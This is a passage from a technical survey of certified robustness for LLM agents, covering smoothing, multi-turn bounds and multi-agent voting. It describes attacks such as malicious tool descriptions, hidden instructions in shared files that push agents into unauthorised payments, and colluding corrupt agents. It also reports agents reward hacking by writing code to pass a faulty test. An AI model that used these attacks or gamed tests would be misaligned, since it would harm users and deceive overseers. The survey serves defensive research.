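None of this protects against a tool that can return arbitrary false values. The gate approved every fabricated record when the returned values were far enough from the truth, because each record was safe as written and the true values were outside the declared range. CAGE therefore depends on the agent calling a legitimate tool.

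### Attacks on the choice of tool

The tool-choice certificate of Ghitu and Wicker covers poisoned training examples but not the tool descriptions that an agent reads while choosing.

In *Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) examine attacks made through tool descriptions. They called their method ToolCert in the first version and LLMCert-T in the 2026 revision. They consider a registry where anyone can publish a tool. A search program compares a user's request with 300 tool descriptions and shortlists ten, and a language model picks one. The model cannot inspect the tools' code, so it relies on their names, descriptions and parameters. The attacker can add five tools but cannot alter existing ones.

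Yeon and colleagues reject smoothing because it was built for continuous changes to embeddings, but this reason is too broad, since ablation works on discrete parts of an input. A stronger objection is that often only one tool on the shortlist can do the task. If the defender shows the model a random five of the ten tools, the right one is missing from half of the samples, so it cannot win a secure majority. A lone true entry in an agent's memory has the same problem.

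LLMCert-T instead specifies a distribution of attacks and samples from it. A language model writes the malicious descriptions from a fixed prompt. Depending on the attack, a program then copies the parameters of genuine tools, replaces letters with Cyrillic look-alikes, or adds labels such as "v2" and "[official]". After each round, the attacking model receives the agent's choice and writes five new descriptions. A trial counts as a success only if the agent makes an acceptable choice in all ten rounds.

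The main experiment ran 1,000 trials for each type of attack, 200 with each of five random seeds. The agent used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, and the attacker used Gemma 3 with four billion. Yeon and colleagues used the number of successes to calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound with 95% confidence.

| Tools the attacker adds | Successful trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Appealing tools that do not do the job | 18% | 20% |
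| Near-copies that fill the shortlist | 18% | 20% |
| Tools that demand excessive permissions | 63% | 65% |
| Tools whose descriptions provoke a refusal | 70% | 73% |
| Tools for a related but different task | 72% | 75% |

In one failure, a user wanted to book a meeting room, and the agent chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]". The tool was described as a verified booking service, but it booked nothing.

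Without an attack, the agent chose correctly 77% of the time. That figure is for a single choice, so part of the drop could come from having to succeed ten times in a row. This part is probably small, because the trials in the last row of the table also lasted ten rounds and the agent still succeeded in 72% of them. But repeated attempts do help the attacker. With appealing but useless tools, the upper bound was 50% after one round and 20% after ten. Even one added tool per round lowered the ten-round bound to 39%.

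A better search program would solve only part of the problem. In the first version of the study, accuracy under attack was 28% with ordinary search and 44% when the experimenters made sure the right tool was on the shortlist. Known defences also helped less once the attacker adapted to them. A filter for unnatural text raised the bound for near-copies from 20% to 39%, but the bound fell back to 24% when the attacker wrote descriptions to pass the filter.

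The results depend on a judge, another language model that decides whether the chosen tool was acceptable. Its labels agreed with human ones on 93% of 200 outcomes. Yeon and colleagues adjusted their bounds for bad choices that the judge had accepted, which lowered the 20% bound for appealing tools to 18%. But an upper bound on success needs to account for good choices that the judge rejected, which happened in one of 40 checked cases for this attack. If the same rate held across all 1,000 trials, the bound would rise to about 23%, and the agent would still look fragile.

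A larger limitation is that the four agents in the main tests had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026. Malicious tools developed against these four also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the upper bounds on success were 40% to 55%, but this is weak evidence about newer agents.

### An average attack and the worst attack

LLMCert-T uses the same Clopper–Pearson calculation as randomised smoothing, but it samples attacks rather than noise drawn by the defender. In smoothing, a theorem extends the result to every change in the perturbation set. No theorem extends LLMCert-T's result to other attacks, so the 20% applies only to the declared attacker, the tested set of tools and the chosen type of request.

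The revised study reports an upper bound on success, which is sound evidence of fragility. If an agent succeeds at most 20% of the time against attacks drawn from one distribution, an attacker who is free to choose the best strategy can keep its success rate at or below 20%.

The first version described its lower bounds as worst-case guarantees, which overstates them. An agent that succeeds at least 95% of the time against the declared attacks might still fail every time against an attacker who writes different descriptions. The company running the payment agent could use LLMCert-T to reject a model that selects fake supplier-lookup tools, but a good score would not prove that the model is safe to connect to an open registry.

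## Do the guarantees survive many steps and turns?

Most of the guarantees so far cover one decision about one input. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each can affect the next, which causes three problems. Sampling has more chances to produce a false certificate, an attacker can use what one step reveals to plan the next, and each turn brings another small chance of an unsafe reply. A little extra sampling keeps false certificates rare. Some proofs also hold against attackers who adapt, provided their changes stay within a limit for the whole run. A defender can reduce the recurring risk of an unsafe reply only by making each reply safer or the conversation shorter.

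### False certificates accumulate

If a company certifies 1,000 decisions, each certificate may have up to a 0.001 chance of being false. If the sampling errors are independent, the chance that at least one certificate is false can reach 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If they are not independent, the only general limit is the sum of the individual chances, which here is 100%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the total failure rate the company will accept by the number of certificates. If the total is 0.001 and there are 1,000 certificates, each one is allowed a failure rate of one in a million. The number of copies needed grows only logarithmically as the failure rate falls, so a unanimous vote needs about twice as many copies as it would at a rate of 0.001.

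| For one certificate | Failure rate 0.001 | Failure rate 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest unanimous copies that certify anything | 10 | 20 |
| Unanimous copies needed to establish a 99% vote share | 688 | 1,375 |
| Largest radius from 100 copies | 1.50σ | 1.13σ |
| Largest radius from 1,000 copies | 2.46σ | 2.21σ |

*Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) recommends Holm's correction where it applies, because it is never worse than Bonferroni's. Holm's correction applies the strictest rate only to the certificate with the strongest evidence, then a slightly looser rate to each one after it. The gain is usually small. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which certifies a label for every pixel of an image, the choice of correction changed the results by at most about 2%.

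Holm's method ranks all the results before issuing any certificate, so it doesn't suit an agent that must act on one email before the next arrives. Such an agent can instead set its failure rates in advance, for example 0.001/(t(t + 1)) for certificate number t. These rates never add up to more than 0.001, however long the agent runs. The thousandth certificate gets a rate of about one in a billion, and 30 unanimous copies can still certify something at that rate.

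The correction makes all the certificates valid together, but each covers only changes to the input at its own step. If an attack changes what the agent writes at one step, the next step's input may fall far outside the perturbation set its certificate covers.

### Unsafe replies recur

If a chatbot replies safely with probability at least 0.95 at every turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, it gets through ten turns safely with probability at least 0.95^10, or about 0.60. This lower bound falls to 0.36 for 20 turns and 0.08 for 50. To guarantee a 90% chance of staying safe throughout, the chatbot needs a per-turn probability of at least 0.9895 for ten turns and 0.9979 for 50. Taking more samples would give a more precise estimate of the per-turn probability but would not raise it.

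*TRACE* (2026) gives the matching upper limit. If every turn carries at least a 5% risk after any safe history, the chance of ten safe turns is at most 0.60. Neither calculation requires the turns to be independent, but both need a probability that holds after every possible history. An average, such as the averaged attack curves for SmoothLLM, is not enough. If 5% of users know a phrase that always produces an unsafe reply and nobody else ever gets one, average safety is 95% over one turn or ten, but zero for those users.

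In *GenOS*, Priami (2026) applies the same reasoning to coding agents that rewrite a program until a checker accepts it. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least p after any history of failures, the chance that n attempts all fail is at most (1 − p)^n. Priami warns that an average success rate can hide failures that keep repeating.

Retrying also gives an imperfect checker more chances to make a mistake. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 9.6%. A checker that never accepts an unsafe result doesn't have this problem. Priami proves that every program such a checker accepts is correct, regardless of the model or the number of attempts. Likewise, a payment gate that enforces a written policy exactly doesn't weaken with repeated use.

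These calculations concern the chance that every reply passes a check, but a conversation can be harmful even if each reply passes. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation and proposes scoring the whole session. A fraudster might ask the payment agent in separate emails who approves invoices, what size of invoice needs a second approval, and when the approver is on holiday. Each answer might be acceptable alone, but together they would help the fraudster choose an amount and a date, which a certificate for each answer would not detect.

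### An attacker who reacts to earlier steps

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) extended the proof to attackers who adapt during a run. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, such as points in a video game. At each step the agent observes the game and acts. The attacker can alter each observation, and the defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to every one.

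The one-step proof compares two distributions of noisy inputs that have the same shape and differ only in their centres. An adaptive attacker can change the shape. Suppose the agent's first move reveals whether the first noise value was positive or negative. The attacker could then raise the second observation in one case and lower it in the other. This moves two halves of the joint distribution over both steps in opposite directions, so the half-space calculation no longer applies.

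One alternative is to certify every action separately. But if a single action lacks a certificate, the guarantee for the total reward is lost, even if that action hardly mattered. In the game Pong, for instance, a player's moves matter much more when the ball is close to the paddle. Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the outcome of the whole episode and limit the attacker's total change:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ B

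Here δ_t is the change at step t and T is the number of steps. The attacker may divide the budget B in any way, including saving it for the decisive moment. If the agent achieves some result, such as winning, with probability p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

This is the formula for a single image, with the budget for the episode in place of the length of one change. The proof works backwards from the last step. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the combined length of the attacker's last two changes matters, and a single change of that length at the earlier step is just as harmful. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first step, before the attacker has learned anything, and the one-step proof then applies. The bound is the best possible because in some games the outcome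 depends only on the first observation.

An attacker who can change every observation by r has a total budget of r√T over T steps, so the guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. The table shows the guarantee for an agent that wins 90% of the time without an attack, when r is a tenth of the noise level σ.

| Steps in the episode | Total budget | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | 88% |
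| 25 | 0.5σ | 78% |
| 100 | 1.0σ | 61% |
| 400 | 2.0σ | 24% |

Kumar and colleagues bounded the average reward by applying the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and adding up the results. They estimated these probabilities from 10,000 episodes without an attacker. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, they estimated the probability of surviving to each step at 99.975% confidence, so that they could have 95% confidence in all 200 estimates at once.

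In Cartpole and a one-goal version of Pong, the smoothed agent was guaranteed more reward under any attack within the budget than the undefended agent actually earned under one particular attack. For a full game of Pong, which runs until one side has 21 goals, the method gave no useful guarantee, because the proof also has to cover games in which one early change ruins everything that follows. In Pong, a lost goal hardly affects the next one. *CROP* (2021) gives related bounds on total reward by smoothing either the whole trajectory or each state separately.

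Running the smoothed agent takes no more computation than running the original, because each step uses one noisy observation rather than a vote over many. But the guarantee covers only the average over episodes, not any particular decision. Estimating it requires thousands of complete episodes without an attacker. For the payment agent, that would mean simulating a mailbox, an accounts database and a bank.

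A similar argument works for text. Suppose the agent skips each incoming email with probability q, and the attacker sends at most r malicious ones, choosing each after seeing how the agent handled the last. With probability at least q^r, the agent skips all the malicious emails and the episode runs as it would have without the attack. The chance of a good outcome therefore falls by at most 1 − q^r. This bound holds even though the attacker adapts, because the attacker must send each email before the agent randomly decides whether to skip it. But if the agent handles 95% of episodes correctly when there is no attack, guaranteeing more than 50% against one malicious email requires it to skip more than 55% of its email. An agent that skips that much email is unlikely to reach 95% in the first place.

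### Looking at the same input several times

An agent may also reread the same material, for example by skimming an email and then going back to the relevant part. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) certify systems that choose each step based on earlier ones, provided that they add fresh noise to the input at every step. The first smoothing certificates also came from differential privacy, but this paper uses a newer version of it that gives the same radius as the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

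Privacy theory also supplies a rule for combining steps. If step i uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_i, the whole procedure is equivalent to a single step with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_k²

The usual formula then gives the certified radius, with the vote shares measured on the output of the whole procedure.

Two looks, each with noise of 0.5, are equivalent to one look with noise of 0.35. With vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius falls from 0.64 to 0.45. After 100 looks the equivalent noise is 0.05, and keeping it at 0.5 would require noise of 5 in each look.

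The radius shrinks because the system gets more information about the input. Averaging k noisy copies of an image, all made in advance, leaves noise with the same σ as k adaptive steps. Lyu and colleagues conclude that adaptation itself does not reduce the radius.

Their image classifier makes two passes over a picture. The first pass identifies which parts matter, and the rest is masked for the second. Masking helps against an attacker who may change every pixel slightly, because the masked pixels are no longer open to attack and the second pass needs less noise. It does not help against an attacker limited only by the overall length of the change, who could concentrate the change on the visible pixels.

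One task was to tell from a photograph of a face whether the mouth was slightly open. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy against changes of about one grey level per pixel rose from 45% to 79%. On ImageNet, against changes of a quarter of a grey level per pixel, it rose only from 48.9% to 50.5%. Certifying one small CIFAR-10 image took 26 seconds instead of 12.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the method to a long series of denoising steps. The protection at each step may depend on earlier results as long as the total privacy loss stays below a limit fixed in advance. An agent could in principle manage its own reading in this way, but a single step without noise (σ_i = 0) would reduce both the combined noise and the certified radius to zero. An agent that classifies a noisy copy of a scanned invoice and then opens the original to read the amount has no certificate of this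 kind for what it does next.

### A certificate for whole conversations

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bound, called MTCR, for conversations with language models. It represents the conversation so far as a list of numbers, called the state. At each turn the attacker sees the state and sends a message within five character edits of a reference message. The aim is to certify the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that the conversation stays safe for k turns.

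Let p be the lowest probability of a safe next turn over all safe states and permitted messages. The conversation then stays safe for k turns with probability at least p^k. No better bound holds without further assumptions, because the probability is exactly p^k when every reply is safe with probability p regardless of what came before.

MTCR therefore assumes some structure and sorts states into groups called modes. For each mode, it takes the lowest probability that the next state is safe and in the same mode, and for each move between modes, the lowest probability that the next state is safe. The compositional bound multiplies these probabilities along the worst possible sequence of modes.

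In a worked example with 20 turns, 17 stay within a mode at 0.98 each and three change mode at 0.7 each, so the product is 0.24. Liu and colleagues compare this with p^20 with p = 0.9, which is 0.12. But p is the minimum over all turns, including those that change mode, so in this example p can be at most 0.7.

The tests covered six models from 2023 and 2024. For three of them, the table compares the bounds with the share of conversations that stayed safe under a scripted attack that moves from harmless questions to a harmful request.

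| Model | Turns | p^k | MTCR bound | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 5 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 38% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 22% |

Even if the bound for GPT-4o is correct, it allows a 68% chance of an unsafe reply within ten turns. There are also good reasons to doubt the bounds.

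One result concerns safety persistence. A safe state's margin is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system is persistent with parameter β if, from any safe state and for any permitted message, the next state is safe and keeps a set fraction of the margin with probability at least β. Liu and colleagues prove that k turns are then all safe with probability at least β^k, and present this bound as an improvement on p^k when β is greater than p.

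By their definitions, β can never be greater than p. Turns that are safe and keep enough margin are a subset of safe turns, so they cannot be more likely. This also holds for the state and message at which safety is lowest, where the probability of a safe turn is p. The theorem is correct, but β^k is never better than p^k. For LLaMA-2, the reported β (0.79) is higher than the reported p (0.78), but they estimated β from 100 samples per mode, so a difference of 0.01 is well within sampling error.

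The combined bound, which supplies the MTCR figures in the table, has a similar problem. It equals the compositional product multiplied by β once for each change of mode. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound cannot exceed the compositional one. Yet for LLaMA-2 the reported combined bound is higher, at 0.36 against 0.34 for five turns and 0.13 against 0.11 for ten. The printed algorithm cannot have produced these values either, because it gives every mode except the starting one an initial value of zero and then takes minimums. Its combined bound is therefore zero whenever some mode does not contain the starting state.

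More basically, the estimates don't measure what the theorems require. The theorems need the lowest probability of a safe response across all states in a mode and all permitted messages, but Liu and colleagues use an average, the share of safe responses to about 100 randomly altered prompts per mode. If one altered prompt in 1,000 always broke the model, 100 random draws would miss it 90% of the time, although the true minimum would be zero. A confidence interval does not help, because it accounts only for error in the average. Ordinary smoothing uses the Neyman–Pearson argument to derive a bound on the minimum from the average, but MTCR has no equivalent step.

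Liu and colleagues report that measured safety was always higher than the bound. This is weak support, because the scripted attack follows fixed templates and does not respond to the model's answers. In conversations of more than five turns, the additional messages are harmless filler. The original attack, Crescendo, does adapt, and they report that it succeeds almost every time in fewer than ten turns. Crescendo changes the meaning of messages and not just a few characters, so the formal guarantee does not cover it. MTCR states the problem clearly, but its published numbers are best read as rough estimates of safety under random typing errors.

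### How errors grow between stages

Multiplying probabilities treats each turn as either safe or unsafe. In a pipeline, a small change can also grow as it passes from one stage to the next. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, describes each stage by two numbers. Its margin m is the size of input change below which its certificate holds and its decision stays the same. Its gain g is the most by which it can multiply a change of that size. The pipeline tolerates any initial change smaller than

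B = the smallest value of m_i / (g₁ · g₂ · … · g_{i−1}) over all stages i

Each stage's margin is divided by the gains of all earlier stages. Suppose one model turns a scanned invoice into a list of numbers, a second turns the numbers into risk scores, and a gate approves or holds the payment. The calculation below uses invented values.

| Stage | Margin | Gain | Amplification by earlier stages | Tolerated initial change |
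|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the invoice | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Scoring the risk | 0.40 | 3 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Gate | 0.90 | – | 6 | 0.15 |

The gate limits how large the initial change can be, even though it has the largest margin, because the first two stages amplify the change. An initial change of 0.15 becomes 0.30 after the first stage and 0.90 after the second, which just reaches the gate's margin.

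A stage that outputs a label can stop the growth. If the label stays the same, the next stage receives exactly the same input, so the gain is zero and later margins no longer matter. In Koomullil's example of a seven-stage retrieval pipeline, the second stage outputs a label, and the tolerated change of 0.12 comes from the first. A smoothed classifier at the start of an agent would also stop the growth, but only if later stages read nothing except its label. Most agents also pass on the original text, so the attacker's words reach every stage.

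Koomullil has checked the proof for two stages in Lean. The version for any number of stages follows by repeating the same step but has no machine-checked proof yet. A larger gap is at the start of the pipeline, where the embedding certificate covers only a declared list of paraphrases and any text whose embedding moves by less than a given margin. Bounding how far an unlisted edit can move the embedding would require a separate assumption about the encoder. The margin is also oddly chosen, because it is the largest shift among the declared paraphrases, so an encoder that is more sensitive to rewording gets a larger margin.

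Nobody has established a usefully small limit on how much text-generating stages amplify changes in their input, since one added "not" can reverse everything an agent does afterwards.

Priami compares probabilities of outcomes instead of distances between texts. Each stage's defect is the largest difference in its output probabilities between two inputs that ought to be equivalent. Defects add up along the pipeline instead of multiplying, because further processing cannot make two probability distributions easier to tell apart. If three stages have defects of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, replacing an email with an equivalent one changes the probability of approval by at most eight percentage points.

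Like the quantities in MTCR, a defect is a worst case over all equivalent inputs, while sampling covers only the pairs tested. Even testing 1,000 pairs of prompts requires about 318,000 runs per prompt by Priami's formula, given two possible outcomes, a precision of one percentage point and a total failure rate of 0.001. The runs must also start from the same state, because the output of a model service that stores earlier calls does not depend on the prompt alone. *GenOS* demonstrates the theory on six small sorting programs and reports no defect for any language model.

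A company can avoid these unknowns by smoothing the whole pipeline. It makes many randomly altered copies of the email, runs every stage on each copy, and takes a vote on the final decision. The theorem treats all the stages together as the base model, so their gains and defects don't matter. If the alteration hides words, for example, the ablation limits stay the same however many stages follow. But no stage may read the original email, and each vote requires a complete run, including the tool calls, in a copy of the environment where no money moves.

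## What can be certified about a group of agents?

Smoothing a whole pipeline protects it against changes to the email it receives, but not against a corrupt agent inside it. Companies often give one task to several agents, hoping they will correct one another's mistakes. The strongest guarantee for such a group applies when the agents answer separately and then vote. If the majority is large enough, a limited number of corrupt agents cannot change the result, whatever they write. The guarantee fails once the agents read one another's answers, and it does not help if a single attack deceives them all.

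### Smoothing the numbers that agents share

*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to agents that have to converge on the same number. Each agent holds a state between 0 and 1, which could stand for a position or an opinion. In every round, a language model takes the agent's state and its neighbours' states as input and produces a new state for the agent. A corrupt agent may, with some probability, report a state that differs from its true one by up to a fixed amount. An honest agent's model may also hallucinate.

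The defence has two layers. Before an agent uses a neighbour's state, it queries the neighbour several times with slightly different inputs and combines the answers. It then runs its own model on several copies of everything it has received, each with Gaussian noise added, and takes a trimmed mean of the outputs (an average that leaves out the most extreme values). The agent starts with a small batch of runs and adds more if the answers vary a lot.

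In the main test, ten agents using GPT-3.5-Turbo formed a ring, and each communicated only with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues measured how far the honest agents' final states were from those in a run without corrupt agents. The average difference was 0.1251 without smoothing and 0.0129 with it, a reduction of about 90%. In a second simulation, ten drones had to fly into formation in an airspace two kilometres long, two wide and one high. Corrupt drones sent false positions, which made their neighbours swerve unnecessarily and broke up the formation. With smoothing, the flight paths stayed close to those flown without an attack.

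The paper's theorem explains only part of this. It is Cohen and colleagues' theorem, but it treats regions of possible states as the classes. If region A is the most likely to contain an agent's new state, it remains the most likely under any change to the received states within the certified radius. The guarantee covers one agent in one round.

However, the agents use the trimmed mean rather than a vote on regions, and the trimmed mean can lie in a region where none of the samples fell. Suppose 60 of 100 runs give 0 and 40 give 1. Dropping the ten lowest and ten highest values leaves a mean of 0.375. If the regions are the lower, middle and upper thirds of the scale, the agent moves to the middle third, although the lower third is the most likely region. A guarantee for the trimmed mean would have to limit how far it can move. The percentile bounds that Chiang and colleagues used for medians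 could probably supply one, because a trimmed mean averages the percentiles that remain, but Hu and colleagues do not derive it.

The adaptive sample size is also a problem because a Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the number of samples doesn't depend on their own results. An agent could meet this condition by calculating the bound from the second batch alone. But in the printed formula, the size of the second batch is proportional to the variance of the first, up to a maximum. An agent whose first answers all agree therefore takes no second batch, and any certificate at a failure rate of 0.001 needs at least ten samples.

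### From one agent to the network

Hu and colleagues make two claims about the network as a whole, both without proof. One is that a disturbance shrinks each time it passes through an agent. For an agent with certified radius r, they give the approximation

outgoing disturbance ≈ incoming disturbance × (1 − Φ(r/σ))

Since Φ(0) is one half, an agent with a certified radius of zero would still remove half of the disturbance, even though smoothing guarantees no robustness for that agent. After five such agents, about 3% of the disturbance would remain.

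The formula also fails when the radius is large. Consider an agent that simply adopts its neighbour's state. If that state is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and region A is the lower half of the scale, 99.87% of the noisy copies stay in A and the certified radius is 0.3. According to the formula, a disturbance of 0.1 should shrink to about 0.0001, but the agent passes it on in full, moving from 0.2 to 0.3. The certificate's guarantee that the state stays in the lower half still holds, but the state can move a long way within that region. An agent could also amplify the disturbance, as stages of a pipeline can.

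Hu and colleagues' other claim is that the share of corrupt agents a group can tolerate is proportional to the smallest certified radius divided by the largest false report. They give no constant of proportionality, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how many corrupt agents a group can tolerate. The formula also omits the layout of the network, which matters because a single corrupt agent in a ring supplies half of the input each of its neighbours receives from other agents.

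Repeated queries help against a neighbour that gives false answers only occasionally. If each answer is independently false with probability 0.2, a majority of nine answers is false only 2% of the time. But a corrupt agent can repeat the same lie, and if it reports 0.9 every time, the trimmed mean is 0.9. Adaptive sampling makes this worse because it makes the fewest queries when answers are constant, while an honest agent's answers vary with the noise in its input. Hu and colleagues note that a lie must be consistent to get through, but a program can easily repeat one. Their simulation introduced false information with a set probability, so it provides little evidence about an agent that lies consistently.

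### Certificates for each agent's observations

Smoothing can also protect each agent in a team against errors in what it observes. In *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each agent has a certified radius at each step, and the team's radius is the smallest of these. If no agent's observation changes by more than the team's radius, no agent changes its action.

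Such a radius may provide little information about the team actually in use. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking one another. Without an attack, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals, but only 2.5% did in the worst of 21 attack settings. Training on attacked observations raised the worst result to 59.2%, and adding a term that favours larger certified radii raised it to 77.5%.

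The certificates apply to a smoothed version of the robots' policy, which Ahmed did not deploy because smoothing lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65%. The policy with the largest average radius performed worst of the five when run without smoothing. Its radius was 0.207, close to the maximum of 0.22 possible with 500 noisy copies, but its success rate was 57.5% without an attack and 0.8% in the worst setting. The radii were also small compared with the attacks. Each observation has 75 numbers, so an attack that changes every number by 0.20 has a length of 1.73, while the best policy's average radius was 0.141.

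### Votes among separate agents

None of these certificates covers an agent that the attacker controls completely, but a vote among several agents can be certified even if some of them are controlled this way. Suppose ten agents judge an invoice separately and a simple program counts their votes. As with partitioned retrieval, each corrupt agent can move at most one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the result is safe from m corrupt agents if the lead is larger than 2m. An 8–2 vote has a lead of six, so two corrupt agents cannot change the result, but three could produce a tie. A unanimous vote is safe from four.

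The company must trust the program that counts the votes and know an upper limit on m. The honest agents' votes must stay the same whatever the corrupt agents do. The honest agents' errors need not be independent, so ten copies of a model with the same blind spot can produce a valid certificate for a wrong answer.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that a voting rule cannot overcome a corrupt majority if it uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. Suppose three of five agents vote "approve" and two vote "hold". The three could be honest and the two corrupt, or the other way round. The votes are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same result, which is wrong in one of them.

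Protocols for distributed computing certify a vote by collecting 2f + 1 signatures on the same result, where f is the maximum number of members that may be corrupt. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such a certificate records a group's decision but not its grounds. In one example, eight honest agents voted 5–3 that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two corrupt agents voted that it was sufficient, which tied the vote, and the tie-break rule then gave them a certified win. The 2m rule would have certified nothing, because neither side had a lead.

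### Agents that act on one another's messages

Most groups are useful because their members share information. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, adapted ablation to agents that receive messages. They train an agent to act on k messages chosen at random. In use, the agent works out an action for every possible set of k messages and takes the most frequent one. In a team of N agents it receives N − 1 messages, of which c may be corrupt in any way. The number of sets that contain at least one corrupt message is

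C(N−1, k) − C(N−1−c, k)

If the winning action has more votes than this, at least one of those votes must come from a set of entirely honest messages. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent takes an action that some honest messages would have led to. The agent can check the condition during use without knowing which messages are corrupt.

This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee that the decision will not change. With ten agents and k = 2, there are 36 pairs of messages, and two corrupt messages affect 15 of them. An action with 16 votes meets the condition because at least one vote must come from an honest pair. If the payment agent would approve an invoice after reading just one honest pair, "approve" counts as acceptable, even if every other honest pair would lead it to choose "hold". To guarantee an unchanged decision, the lead must be more than twice the number of affected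 pairs. The table shows how many of the 36 votes each guarantee requires when only two actions are possible.

| Corrupt messages (of nine) | Affected pairs | Votes needed for an action some honest pair supports | Votes needed for an unchanged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 34 |
| 3 | 21 | 22 | impossible |
| 4 | 26 | 27 | impossible |

For numerical actions, the agent takes the median in each dimension. If more than half of the sets contain no corrupt message, each component of the action lies between the lowest and highest values that honest sets recommend. With nine messages, two of them corrupt, k can be at most 2, because 21 of the 36 pairs are clean but only 35 of the 84 triples are. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving speed, where 45 miles per hour is safe if honest messages suggest 40 and 50. A steering action within the honest range can still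 be unsafe. If some honest sets recommend passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the median may lead straight into it.

Because the agent tries every set, no sampling error accumulates over time. If the voting condition holds at every step, the total reward is at least the lowest the base policy could earn with honest sets of messages. Sun and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated agents collecting food and ten distributors managing stock, with k = 2. When a learned attack corrupted one or two messages, rewards stayed close to those without an attack. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that received no messages.

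The messages in these tests were mostly sensor readings and demand figures. In principle, the theorem also covers a language model that reads k written reports at a time, but only if the attacker has not influenced the honest reports. If a corrupt agent persuades an honest one, the honest agent's next message changes too. After one round in which every agent reads every message, all subsequent messages may be affected.

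### How discussion changes the votes

In a multi-agent debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis* (Khan and Dey, 2026) certifies a deadline, measured in rounds, for the group to agree. On a simplified mathematical model of debate, the deadline held in 96% of 24 configurations. But a group misled by a corrupt agent also reaches agreement, so the deadline doesn't protect against attack.

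*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether debate weakens or strengthens attacks. In its standard setting, five GPT-4o agents propose answers and revise them once, then an orchestrator model reads the results and decides. The benchmark has 3,958 test cases based on 356 tasks. For attacks that also work on a single agent, Liu and colleagues divide the effect on the group by the effect on one agent.

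Debate helped with factual questions. False documents in three of the five agents' databases changed correct answers 26% less often than with a single agent. But debate increased the risk in tasks where agents could read files and take actions. Instructions hidden in a shared file led to unauthorised reads or writes 1.2 to 3 times as often as with a single agent, depending on the attacker's goal.

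One of these cases resembles the payment agent. The user asked only for a change of address, but a hidden instruction sent the agents to a file containing a request for payment. A single agent read the file and made only the authorised change. In the group, two agents initially proposed to pay and three did not. After one round of debate, all five supported the payment, and the orchestrator sent the money. A vote on the first answers would have rejected the payment 3–2, but a one-vote lead is too small to certify that result against even one corrupt agent.

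Liu and colleagues also replaced some agents with corrupt ones that argued for the same wrong answer. With three of five corrupt, the final answer became wrong on 28.30% of the questions that the group had previously answered correctly. Three colluding agents would always win a plain vote, so an orchestrator that weighs the evidence did better than any vote could. But it offers no guarantee, and a single corrupt agent changed 14.81% of the answers. These percentages match 15 of 53 questions and 8 of 54, so the true rates are uncertain. Some answers may also have changed through ordinary variation between runs.

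At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, so most of the damage seems to have occurred in the orchestrator's final decision. Newer models resisted better. With GPT-6 Astra in every role, three corrupt agents changed only 3.28% of answers. In a test with GPT-4o, a corrupt orchestrator changed every answer.

Honest agents were much easier to influence in a programming task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told them not to write code just to pass the tests and to report any task they could not complete. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submitted code, 94% of agents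 cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

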